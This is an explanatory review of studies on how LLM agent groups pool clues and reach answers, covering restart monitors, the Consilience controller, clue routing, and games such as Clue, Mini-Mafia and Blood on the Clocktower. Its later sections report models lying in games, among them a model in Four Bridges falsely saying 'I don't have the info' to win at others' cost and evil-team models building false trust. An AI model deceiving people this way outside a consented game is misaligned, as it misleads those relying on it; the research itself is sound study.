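Repetitions are harder to find when people reword them, as the detectives would. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on false news reports about invented people. When three outlets carried the same report word for word, phi4, a small model, accepted 90% of the claims, compared with 21% for a single report. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% with three identical reports and 100% with three differently worded ones. Adding a note that the identical reports all came from one source reduced Gemini's rate to zero but had no significant effect on phi4's. With a similar note on the reworded reports, Gemini still accepted 36% of the claims.

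Current models can handle repeated evidence well if they know where it came from. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other. In one case, three agreeing reports should have counted as 1.70 independent ones, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly that weight. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model run with reasoning off, gave three complete copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports instead of one. The larger models might therefore avoid some of the mistakes that Imel and colleagues found, although agents in a murder mystery rarely know who heard what from whom.

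A rule to count each source only once can reduce accuracy. It made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies, but it made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol got worse because they had already been weighing independent reports correctly. In the gardener case, such a rule should count the detectives' four accusations as one but two separate sightings as two.

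Repetition doesn't affect every model in the same way. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models tested were sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which simulated a social media feed, GPT-5-nano rated repeated statements no truer than new ones. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in CrossProfile, rated them higher on every quality it was asked about, including truth. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models which preferred a government source to social media changed their preference when the social media claim appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same account.

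Reducing repetition would still leave Ines's clue unspoken. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups that received private messages from GPT-5 repeated public ratings about half as often as groups without a facilitator, but they did not disclose significantly more information.

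## Three systems that regulate clue sharing and the moment to answer

A group that avoids repeating itself may still vote before Ines has mentioned 21:40. To prevent this, HiddenBench has agents exchange information for a fixed number of rounds before they decide. In three other systems, a program regulates the group more closely. The first restarts a game when an agent seems unsure, and the second deals out clue cards so that none goes unread. The third, Consilience, chooses an instruction for the group before every message. All three helped agents find the answer more often, though Consilience did about as well without its statistical check as with it.

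### A game that any player can end

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) describes WhoDunitEnv, a deduction game inspired by *Guess Who?*. Agents must pick the culprit from a line-up of suspects who differ in traits such as hats, hobbies and moods. The game ends when any agent accuses a suspect or the turns run out, so one agent that accuses too hastily can lose the game for everyone.

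In the two-player version, an agent called Accuser has a full description of the culprit but no information about the ten suspects. Its partner, Intel, has descriptions of all ten but isn't told which one is guilty. Accuser can ask whether a suspect has a particular feature, ask for general information, or accuse. Intel can answer yes or no, or name a feature and list every suspect who has it.

The other version is closer to a murder mystery. Every agent sees descriptions of all 20 suspects and has its own private facts about the culprit. On its turn, it can share a fact, accuse somebody or skip.

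The agents often struggled when the prompts used words like "accuse" and "culprit", perhaps because of their safety training. Barbi and colleagues therefore had them award a prize to a "winner" instead, which leaves the puzzle unchanged.

### Measuring an agent's uncertainty

A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a probability. Whenever an agent writes a suspect's number, the program takes the probabilities *p* of the ten most likely options and calculates their entropy:

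*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over several options. With natural logarithms, an agent split evenly between suspects 3 and 8 has an entropy of 0.69. An agent that gives suspect 3 a 97% probability and suspect 8 the other 3% has an entropy of 0.13. The program also calculates varentropy, which measures how much −log *p* varies around *H*, and kurtosis, which measures how much of that variation comes from extreme values.

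A simple classifier, called a monitor, uses some of these numbers and the turn count to estimate the chance that the game will succeed. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the program erases the conversation and restarts the game. Barbi and colleagues trained the monitor on 210 games, used 90 more to choose the best version, and tested it on another 180.

These are the average success rates in the two-player version, where each agent has its own monitor and its own limit on restarts:

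| Model | No restarts | Random restarts | Monitor, one restart each | Monitor, two restarts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 62.6% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.6% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.8% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 72.2% |

Restarts at random moments added less than three percentage points, so most of the gain comes from restarting the right games rather than just giving the agents another try. Games took about 1.6 times as many turns with one restart each and 1.9 times as many with two.

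In the version with private facts, one restart raised success by 4 to 7 points, and a second added nothing. For Qwen in this version, the monitor was only about two points better than random restarts.

Hasty accusations were the main problem only for GPT-4o. It accused someone in almost every two-player game, and one restart per game cut its wrong accusations from about 38% of games to 31%. Qwen accused the wrong suspect in about 17% of games but ran out of turns in 23%. With one restart per game, those figures fell to 16% and 14%, so the monitor mainly helped Qwen by keeping games from running out of turns. Llama's results were similar to Qwen's.

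Barbi and colleagues read 50 of Llama's games in which the monitor had triggered a restart. In 48% of them, an agent gave false information. In one of these, the agent Intel listed suspects 1, 4, 8 and 9 as the happy ones, then said that suspect 3 was not sad, although every suspect is either happy or sad. Its mistake ruled out the only suspect who fitted the culprit's description. In 24% of the games, the researchers found nothing wrong.

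Making the agent redo only its own turn did not help. Qwen's success rate was 56.6% with this method and 59.8% when the program did nothing. Redoing one turn would leave any false statement from an earlier turn in the conversation.

### Sixteen clue cards

Han tested whether it is better to use a stronger model or to give a weaker one better access to the clues. In the experiment where workers copy clues into a table for a final model, the clues come from 16 cards. The answer is a letter from A to L, and each card states one logical constraint on it, for example that it is neither K nor E. No worker has enough cards to solve the puzzle alone.

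The workers turn each card into a record with a number, a type of constraint and the letters concerned. A program checks each record against the card the worker saw and adds only valid records to the table.

Han varied how many cards the workers could reach. Three workers with two cards each never produced a table that left only one possible answer. With four cards each, they did so in 94% of trials. Two workers could receive the same card in both of these arrangements. In the third, four workers held four cards each with no repeats, which covered the whole deck, and the table always left one answer. The final model's accuracy rose from 26% to 100% across the three arrangements.

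With the whole deck covered, Llama 3.1 8B beat the larger Llama 3.3 70B by 58 percentage points (95% confidence interval 44 to 72), which puts the larger model at about 42%. Both systems made five model calls and drew on the same cards, but only the smaller model had a program to collect every clue in one table. Better reasoning doesn't let a model deduce what is on a card it hasn't read.

However, better routing here largely means dealing more cards. The workers received six, 12 and 16 cards in total, or 38%, 75% and 100% of the deck, and these percentages almost exactly match the shares of decisive clues in the table. To measure the benefit of routing itself, Han would need to compare different ways of dealing the same number of cards.

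Stronger models may also need less help when they can see all the evidence. In three of Han's other experiments, on changing records, expertise and unreliable reports, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with valid rules for organising the evidence than with deliberately broken ones. DeepSeek V3.2 still did much better with the valid rules.

### How Consilience runs a discussion

Han's workers copy every card they receive, but agents in a discussion must choose what to say. In Consilience, Babu and colleagues use a program to guide that choice. Each round works as follows:

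1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is, and the program averages these beliefs.
2. The program calculates six numbers that describe the discussion.
3. A controller uses them to propose one of four instructions.
4. The program tries all four instructions in separate copies of the discussion and checks whether the proposed one is good enough.
5. It keeps the message from the chosen copy and starts another round, or ends the discussion and takes a vote.

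The six numbers are the group's uncertainty *H*, disagreement between agents *D*, redundancy *R*, evidence gain *G*, the length of the discussion *C* and premature consensus *P*. An LLM judge helps score how far the latest message repeats earlier ones (*R*) and whether it adds a fact that bears on the answer (*G*). The program combines all six into a score, with weights *w* that the researchers fixed in advance:

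*J* = *w*₁*H* + *w*₂*D* + *w*₃*R* − *w*₄*G* + *w*₅*C* + *w*₆*P*

A lower *J* is better. *P* is above zero only in the early rounds, when the average belief in the leading answer, *p*\*, is over 0.70 and *G* is below 0.30. In that case,

*P* = *p*\*(1 − *G*).

Suppose the detectives have talked only about boots, give the gardener an average probability of 80%, and have just heard a message with an evidence gain of 0.1. Then *P* = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

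Two of the instructions deal with disagreement. Challenge asks for evidence for or against the leading answer, and Clarify asks an agent with a different view to explain it. The program sends these to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the average. The other two, SeekEvidence and Route, ask for a new fact or a concise piece of evidence, and the program sends them to the agent that has spoken least. If Ines has said nothing, she will get the next SeekEvidence or Route instruction.

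The controller can be a set of fixed rules, a small neural network or an LLM. One version of the LLM controller can also call a vote.

### The calibration formula

The program judges a proposed instruction by its regret, which is the *J* it leads to minus the lowest *J* that any instruction leads to. Suppose Challenge leads to a *J* of 0.50, SeekEvidence to 0.42, Route to 0.45 and Clarify to 0.60. If the controller proposed Challenge, the regret is 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08.

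The program sets the highest acceptable regret by conformal prediction, a method that derives a threshold from past cases. Babu and colleagues run *n* calibration discussions and record the regret of the controller's proposal in each round. For an error rate *α*, the threshold for a round is the *k*-th smallest of its scores, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 scores and an error rate of 10%, *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.05, the program rejects Challenge and uses SeekEvidence.

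The formula works because a new discussion of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when its score is ranked with the 19 old ones, so the chance that it takes one of the first 18 is 18/20, or 90%.

With eight scores, the formula requires the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist, so the program accepts any proposal. This can happen in later rounds because some of the calibration discussions have already ended.

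### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, in any one round, the controller's proposal will be within the threshold at least 90% of the time. It doesn't cover whether the group will name the right culprit, because *J* measures the state of the discussion and not whether the answer is correct. It also applies to each round separately, so over five rounds, the chance that at least one proposal exceeds its threshold could be as high as 50%.

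The guarantee can fail if new discussions differ from the calibration ones, for instance because the agents use another model or prompt. The program can also cause such a difference itself, since replacing a proposal in an early round may lead the group into situations that did not arise during calibration. Babu and colleagues acknowledge all these limits.

To calculate regret for this check, the program must already have tried all four instructions, so it has found the one with the lowest *J* and could always use it. The threshold only determines when the program accepts a worse instruction, and it saves no model calls.

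### Results, ablations and cost

On HiddenBench, ordinary discussion averaged 27% across 12 models, and agents with every fact averaged 70%. Consilience did better than both:

| Controller | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 82% | 83% |
| LLM | 80% | 80% |
| LLM that can call a vote | 80% | 80% |
| Small neural network | 76% | 77% |

The check made almost no difference to accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because Babu and colleagues appear to have tested the check on 45 of the 65 tasks and kept 20 for calibration (all the scores with the check are multiples of 1/45).

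Small models can gain more from Consilience than from having every fact. With fixed rules and the check, Qwen3-4B was right 73% of the time, compared with 37% in the full-information condition, where agents answer without discussion. Consilience prompts agents to say when a fact rules out an option, which breaks the deduction into smaller steps.

Consilience's prompts may explain part of its advantage over ordinary discussion. They list each agent's private facts under a heading that marks them as visible only to that agent, and they include an instruction to share useful evidence. Li and colleagues' agents had no such heading, and an instruction to share everything alone doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy. A fairer test would give the same prompts to agents in an ordinary discussion.

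Babu and colleagues also removed one instruction at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points without Route and 3.8 without SeekEvidence. Removing Challenge lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, less than one task out of 65, and removing Clarify did not lower it. The controller that could call a vote depended most on the instructions that request evidence, and its accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points when one of them was removed.

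With four agents, each trial in the check needs a new message, an evaluation of it and four updated beliefs, which takes about six model calls. Four trials therefore take about 24 calls per round, compared with about six if the program skips the check and follows the controller.

A much simpler method may be enough. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared groups whose agents only forwarded their private facts with independent agents that used the same total number of tokens. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the groups were right about a third more often, even when the independent agents were counted as right if at least one of them was.

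### When to stop a discussion

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 1,913 transcripts in which agents agreed too early, including 367 in which they stopped even though evidence was missing or uncertain. In 834, the group kept switching or splitting between answers.

Consilience's fixed rules allow a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, when the group strongly favours one answer, disagreement is low and *P* is zero, but they may still stop too soon. In one test with Qwen3-8B, the program picked at random from the instructions within the threshold. The fixed rules averaged three rounds and the LLM that could call a vote averaged five, and both were right less than 65% of the time. The LLM and neural-network controllers averaged nearly ten rounds and were right 83% of the time.

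In Babu and colleagues' main results, letting the LLM controller call a vote reduced the smallest model's accuracy from 33% to 22% and raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 96% to 100%. These results don't fit well with their suggestion that calling an early vote helps smaller models and longer discussion helps larger ones.

Agreement is easy to measure, but it is a poor signal for hidden profiles. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), an LLM judge scores how closely the agents agree after each round, and a statistical test determines whether the debate stops. This can save model calls when everyone has the same facts. In the gardener case, all four detectives suspect the same man at the start, so the test could stop them before anyone shares a private clue.

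A program can instead pass doubtful cases to a person. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) averages the agents' probabilities for each answer and uses the same calibration formula as Consilience to decide which answers to keep. If only one remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides. At an error rate of 5%, this method left several answers or none in 82% of the 586 cases where the agents had agreed on a wrong answer. Simple probability thresholds caught about as many of these errors.

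That system's guarantee concerns the correct answer, but it holds only for a round chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a program that checks after every round and stops the first time one answer remains, because each check is another chance to stop on a wrong answer. The agents also all saw the same exam questions. In hidden profiles, groups often give the right answer a very low probability, so a program calibrated on such groups might have to keep nearly every suspect as a possible answer.

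*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) proposes stopping once a lower bound on the answer's reliability reaches 1 − *α*. The user sets a total risk *β* of acting on a wrong answer, which has three parts:

*β* = *δ* + *α* + *ε*

Here *δ* is the risk that the statistical bound fails, and *ε* allows for details that the program's description of the discussion leaves out. If *β* is 10%, *δ* is 2% and *ε* is 3%, then *α* is 5% and the program stops at 95%. The method assumes that discussions with similar descriptions are similarly reliable. That could easily be false if Ines is silent, because her group may look just like one that has correctly agreed on a gardener in another case.

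Stopping a debate at the right time may not be enough, either. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a model trained both to stop a debate and to choose the final answer. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B agents were right 35.8% of the time when the moderator did both, but 29.4% when it only decided when to stop and the majority chose the answer.

He and colleagues include a rule based on facts instead of agreement. An agent can post its analysis on their "gated blackboard" only after reading every fact. This rule suits a hidden profile well, but the program needs a complete list of the facts.

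### What each system needs in advance

| System | What it needs before play |
|---|---|
| Restart monitor | Finished games with known answers, and access to the model's word probabilities |
| Clue cards | The full deck, a record of who holds each card, and a fixed format for clues |
| Consilience | The possible answers, each agent's private facts marked as private, fixed weights, and calibration discussions of the same kind |

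Of the three systems, the restart monitor needs the most feedback about right and wrong answers, and it can't learn from a game that agents never win. It does work in games of other sizes, since a monitor trained on games with ten suspects also raised Llama's success rate by 14 percentage points in games with six suspects and by about 12 points in games with 14 suspects.

Calibrating Consilience doesn't require correct answers, because *J* doesn't depend on them. After training on only five tasks, its neural network averaged 73% on the other 60, compared with 77% when it trained on all 65.

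### If players can lie

Recent models can lie when it benefits them. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one player learns which room is deadly. In one run, Claude Fable 5 knew but told the others "I don't have the info", planning to take a safe room alone and score two points while another player lost one.

The restart monitor would probably miss such a lie, since an agent can lie without being uncertain. The rules of WhoDunitEnv would also favor a murderer, who could end the game at once by accusing somebody innocent.

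Checking records against cards offers much better protection. When Han put faulty records into the shared pool, the system that checked them was always right, while models that reasoned over the unchecked pool were always wrong. In a murder mystery, a host could check statements against the character sheets in the same way, but this would expose every lie the murderer told and spoil the game. Checking would work better for physical clues that anyone may inspect.

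Han also used simple programs to simulate reporters with a reason to lie. Inspecting 10% of their reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, but punishments had no effect when an inspector couldn't tell a false report from a true one. When Han gave Llama and Mistral models the chance to misreport, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment did not test the rules against lying LLMs.

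Consilience relies on what agents report, so a murderer could claim an extreme belief to get the floor whenever the controller chose Challenge or Clarify, and an invented alibi might count as new evidence. The agents' private beliefs wouldn't be a safe guide either. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), ten agents discussed a factual question, and one attacker left 44.8% of the others with the false answer, compared with 0.6% without an attacker. Consilience would at least make it harder for a murderer to stay quiet, because it asks the agent that has spoken least for evidence.

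### Detecting topic fixation

The restart monitor can catch some cases of topic fixation. In eight of the 50 restarted games that Barbi and colleagues read, an agent kept asking about the same suspect even after it had the relevant information. But the monitor may miss other cases, because agents can discuss a lipstick for six turns without much uncertainty about what to say next. Agents also get no instruction to change the subject after a restart, so they may return to the same topic.

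Han's workers can't get stuck in a discussion because they don't hold one. But their table suggests a direct way to test whether a discussion is stuck. A host with all the character sheets could list the important clues and check which ones nobody had mentioned.

Consilience comes closest to detecting the problem during a conversation. On Ghost Island, the speaking rules let Masato stay silent until turn 9. Yukiko's denial in turn 6 gave the group no useful information, so Consilience's fixed rules would probably have triggered a request for new evidence at that point, which Masato would have provided.

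It could still miss a group that keeps finding new details about one clue. The scores for redundancy and evidence gain apply to the latest message, and *J* doesn't measure how long the group has spent on a subject. If the LLM judge rates the boots as important, a new fact about the mud lowers *J*, even if it is the tenth in a row.

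## Clue, Mini-Mafia and Blood on the Clocktower: deduction among rivals and liars

New evidence helps a group only if it is true and somebody can reason from it. In Clue, the rules make players reveal cards and don't let them lie, so the game mainly tests deduction. Mini-Mafia requires very little deduction, but one player has to choose between an honest witness and a liar. Blood on the Clocktower combines the two problems, and AI models improved at it rapidly during 2026.

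### Clue: six rivals and an envelope

In *How Clued up are LLMs?*, Ansell and Toney-Wails (2026) had six agents play a text version of the board game Clue (Cluedo outside North America). The deck has six suspects, six weapons and nine rooms. One card of each type goes into an envelope, and the program deals the other 18, three to each player. The first player to name all three cards in the envelope wins.

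On each turn in Clue, a player suggests a suspect, a weapon and a room. If other players hold any of those cards, one of them must show a matching card to the player who made the suggestion. The rest see who showed a card, but not which card it was. Suppose somebody suggests Mrs White, the rope and the kitchen, and Player 3 shows a card. A rival who holds the kitchen and has already seen Player 2's Mrs White card can work out that Player 3 has the rope. Players can also make an accusation, but a wrong one puts them out of the game.

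The agents did not have to persuade or trust anyone. The program even listed the suspects, weapons and rooms that each agent had not yet ruled out. At the start of a turn, an agent wrote down which cards it believed other players held, then chose its move.

In the first six games, three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and three on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents solved four of these games. Ansell and Toney-Wails then trained a version of each model on 50 logic puzzles for schoolchildren, with step-by-step solutions. They put one trained copy and two ordinary copies of each model into 12 more games, and no agent solved any of these. Overall, agents solved four of 18 games, or 22%.

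These are the averages for one player in one of the 12 later games:

| Model | Envelope cards in the accusation (out of 3) | Correct deductions | Wrong deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained | 0.58 | 13.1 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained | 0.83 | 6.9 | 2.2 |

After training, GPT-4o-mini made more deductions but worse accusations. Its accusations were only slightly better than guessing after ruling out one card of each type, which would name an average of 0.53 envelope cards correctly (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/8) for a player who held just those three cards and ruled out no others.

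Between 76% and 81% of the deductions were correct, which may be no better than chance. At the start, an agent can't see 18 of the cards, and other players hold 15 of them. An agent that picked unseen cards at random and wrote that other players held them would be right 83% of the time. After rivals had shown it five cards, it would still be right 77% of the time.

The wrong deductions were also very damaging. A card outside an agent's own hand is either in another player's hand or in the envelope, so an agent that wrongly places one with another player has usually ruled out part of the solution and can't win unless it notices the mistake. Some Gemini agents did notice that their notes were inconsistent, but one concluded that "the entire game state is impossible" instead of looking for its own error. Ordinary Gemini agents also failed to use the required answer format about eight times per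 game. Training reduced this to about three, but raised GPT-4o-mini's failures from almost none to about five.

All four versions were about equally precise, so the results give little support to Ansell and Toney-Wails's conclusion that precise reasoning matters more than a large number of deductions. Agents solved four of the first six games and none of the 12 later ones, a drop that luck is unlikely to explain (the chance is about 1 in 200). The ordinary copies also made worse accusations in the later games, and Ansell and Toney-Wails suggest that the trained players changed what information came out. Luck may still have helped in the first six games, since one Gemini agent won on its first turn, after at most five suggestions from other players.

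Both models are much weaker than today's best, so 22% is a poor guide to how current models would do. But the games show that an agent can draw the wrong conclusion even with plenty of reliable evidence.

### Mini-Mafia: one witness and one liar

Clue players can show a card as proof, but a witness usually has only their word. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces this problem to a conversation between three players. Its game, Mini-Mafia, starts with a mafioso (the murderer), a detective and two villagers. At night, the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors exchange two rounds of short public messages, then vote on whom to arrest. The town wins if they arrest the mafioso, and otherwise the mafioso wins.

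The detective knows one private fact that would settle the case, and the mafioso has a strong reason to deny it. These two normally vote against each other, so the surviving villager decides the game. The villager can't just trust anyone who claims to be the detective, because the mafioso can make the same claim and the real detective might be dead.

Costa and Vicente score the three roles with one formula, in which *p* is the mafioso's chance of winning:

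ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing and *v* is the villager's skill at detecting. If *m* and *d* are equal, or *v* is zero, the mafioso wins half the time. If *d* is 0.5 higher than *m*, the mafioso wins 38% of games when *v* is 1 and 27% when *v* is 2.

A high *v* doesn't always help the town. If *m* is 0.5 higher than *d*, the mafioso wins 62% of games when *v* is 1 and 73% when *v* is 2. So *v* measures how strongly the villager responds to whoever makes the better case. It works as a measure of detection because the detective usually makes the better case; mafiosos won only 35% of all games.

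Ten models played 14,000 games, with 100 games for each of 140 combinations of players. When Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to some combinations and used it to predict the others, their predictions were typically off by about nine percentage points. Chance alone can cause an error of up to five points in a set of 100 games.

The table shows how often each model's side won, averaged from the raw results. For each role, the other two players were copies of a single model, and five models took turns as that pair.

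| Model | As mafioso | As villager | As detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.8% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.2% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6% | 54.4% | 70.8% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35.4% | 83.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32.6% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 57.8% | 74.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6% | 55.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.2% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
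| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 56.0% | 22.6% |

A different model did best in each role. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective but only sixth as a mafioso and as a villager. Claude Sonnet 4 was the third-best mafioso and the worst villager. Across all its games as a villager, it was right 50.6% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be.

These results separate sharing a clue from using it more clearly than most murder mysteries can. As detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed its finding in the first round in 99.8% of its games. When it played both the detective and the mafioso, the town won 98% of games with Grok 3 Mini as the villager but only 65% with another copy of GPT-5 Mini. Both villagers had received the same kind of evidence, but Grok 3 Mini made much better use of it.

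Even Grok 3 Mini could do little as the villager when the detective did not reveal its role. When Grok 3 Mini played both the villager and the mafioso, the town won 97% of games with Claude Opus 4.1 as the detective and 28% with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games as detective.

### Choosing whom to believe

In one game, GPT-5 Mini plays Diana, the detective, who immediately announces that she investigated Bob and he is the mafioso. Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager Alice, asks Diana why she investigated Bob. Alice then says that Bob seems defensive and that she is "leaning toward believing Diana", but she votes to arrest Diana. An LLM judge that read only the discussion would probably have concluded that Alice had accepted the evidence.

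In another game, the detective, Bob, correctly accuses Alice of being the mafioso. Alice replies that she is the real detective and that she investigated Diana and found her to be a villager. Diana knows she is a villager, so she takes this as confirmation and votes against Bob. But Alice could work out Diana's role without investigating her. Bob's accusation had revealed that he was the detective, so Diana, the third player, had to be a villager. Alice's claim about Diana was therefore no evidence that Alice was the detective.

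Waiting to reveal a fact can also make it less believable. In one of Costa and Vicente's games with eight rounds of discussion, a detective played by DeepSeek V3.1 waits until both other players have challenged him before accusing the mafioso. He explains that an early claim would have made him a target. This is a good reason in ordinary Mafia, where the mafioso can kill the detective the next night, but Mini-Mafia ends with the vote. The villager decides that a real detective would have spoken sooner and votes against him.

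Details unrelated to the evidence also affected trust. Detectives won 71.7% of games when they spoke last and 64.6% overall, and mafiosos gained about as much from speaking last. Players called Bob won about two percentage points more often than players called Diana. The rankings also depend on the instructions. When Costa and Vicente replaced a prompt of about 800 words with one of 12, the models' new deception scores correlated with the original scores at only about 0.5.

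### Blood on the Clocktower

Mini-Mafia ends after a single vote, while liars in Blood on the Clocktower may have to keep their lies consistent over several in-game days. Every player has a secret role, usually with a special power. Only the evil players know who their teammates are. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and each night the lead evil player, the Demon, kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

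The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, reports on 386 games between AI models. In each game, copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Elo is a rating system from chess that converts a difference in points into an expected win rate:

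1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) = 0.92

GPT-6 Astra should therefore win about 92% of its games against Claude Opus 4.6. Its lead over OpenAI's own GPT-5.4, released in March, is even larger. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) reports a gap of 580 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 97%.

An overall rating doesn't show whether a model is good at lying or at catching liars, because the model earns points for both. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, lists win rates for each side. Two of its leading models have almost identical ratings, 1747 for Kimi K2.6 and 1743 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. But Kimi won 76% of its games on the good team and 74% on the evil team, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. Kimi had played only 34 matches and MiMo only 26, so these differences could be due to chance.

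Blanco reports that OpenAI's models led in Patel's games because of their results as the good team, where they were more sceptical of isolated evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were nearly equal as the evil team. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that the newer OpenAI models stand out more for detecting lies than for telling them.

### How a true report protected the Demon

In one game that Patel describes, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 played the good team. Harper, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who might be evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team even after he dies. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him. "I'm expendable," he wrote, "especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."

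The Undertaker is a good player who learns the role of anyone the group executes. Harper accused Alex, and the good players executed him. The Undertaker told everyone that Alex had been the Baron and concluded that Harper's information was real. Harper became the most trusted player in the game, kept killing the good players at night, and won.

The Undertaker clearly and truthfully shared an important private fact, and the others believed it, but they drew the wrong conclusion about Harper. An honest Investigator might well accuse a real evil player, but so might the Demon, who knows exactly who the evil players are.

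Suppose the good players think there is a 70% chance that Harper is good. They estimate that an honest Investigator would accuse a real evil player 80% of the time, and that an evil Harper would do so with probability *s*. After the Undertaker's report, the chance that Harper is good is

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × *s*).

If they assume that evil players never sacrifice a teammate, *s* is zero and they can be certain that Harper is good. The chance falls to 90% if *s* is 0.2, and to 76% if *s* is 0.6. A true report can therefore justify complete trust or hardly any extra trust, depending on how likely the group thinks an evil player is to sacrifice a teammate.

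Forced disclosure almost eliminated failures on HiddenBench, where the pooled facts leave only one correct answer, but it would not solve this problem. In the Clocktower game, the Undertaker's report is consistent with Harper either lying or telling the truth, so the group would need separate evidence about Harper to decide which.

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team. The good players had correctly accused the Demon, but one of his teammates could become the new Demon if he died. She joined the accusers and proposed a misleading test, in which they would next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint if the game continued after the Demon's execution. That player really was the Saint, and the good team loses immediately if it executes the Saint.

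The test seemed fair because the Demon's death normally ends the game. The Saint accepted it, not knowing that another player could take the Demon's place. Only players on the evil team knew this, so the good players could have pooled everything they knew and still misread the result.

The evil player had written in her private reasoning that the others would have no way to know she had become the Demon. Records like this make deliberate deception easier to recognise than in the Ghost Island conversations, where an evasive answer could also come from confusion.

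### Does the progress carry over to cooperative groups?

The Clocktower results are good evidence that models have become better at long games in which teams must plan together and judge what others tell them. The evil teams also cooperated, as when Alex understood how his role could help Harper and offered the idea unprompted. But evil players know who their teammates are from the start, so they have less to find out from each other than the detectives in the gardener case do.

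For the good team, Clocktower removes one of the main obstacles in HiddenBench, where agents aren't told that their facts differ. Clocktower players know that others have private information and that they need it to win. A model could therefore share clues well in Clocktower and still fail to mention them in an ordinary meeting.

Strong reasoning doesn't guarantee that agents will pool facts well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved nearly all the HiddenBench tasks when it had every fact, but fewer than half in ordinary discussion. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra on a cooperative hidden profile.

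The scepticism that helps against liars might even hurt an honest group, where a clue known to only one player still deserves full weight. Only Ines knows that the victim was alive at 21:40, while three or four detectives can confirm the quarrel and the muddy boots. An agent used to playing against Demons might therefore give her clue too little weight.

Elo ratings only compare teams with each other, so they don't measure how much of the available information a good team used. According to Blanco, the benchmark's website has published 538 games with every player's full reasoning, which could help to measure this. Researchers could count how many of the good players' private facts came up before each vote, then give a new agent all the private facts and the public discussion and ask it to name the Demon. If the new agent did much better than the original team, the good players had probably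 kept too much to themselves. If it also trusted Harper, sharing more would not have saved the team.
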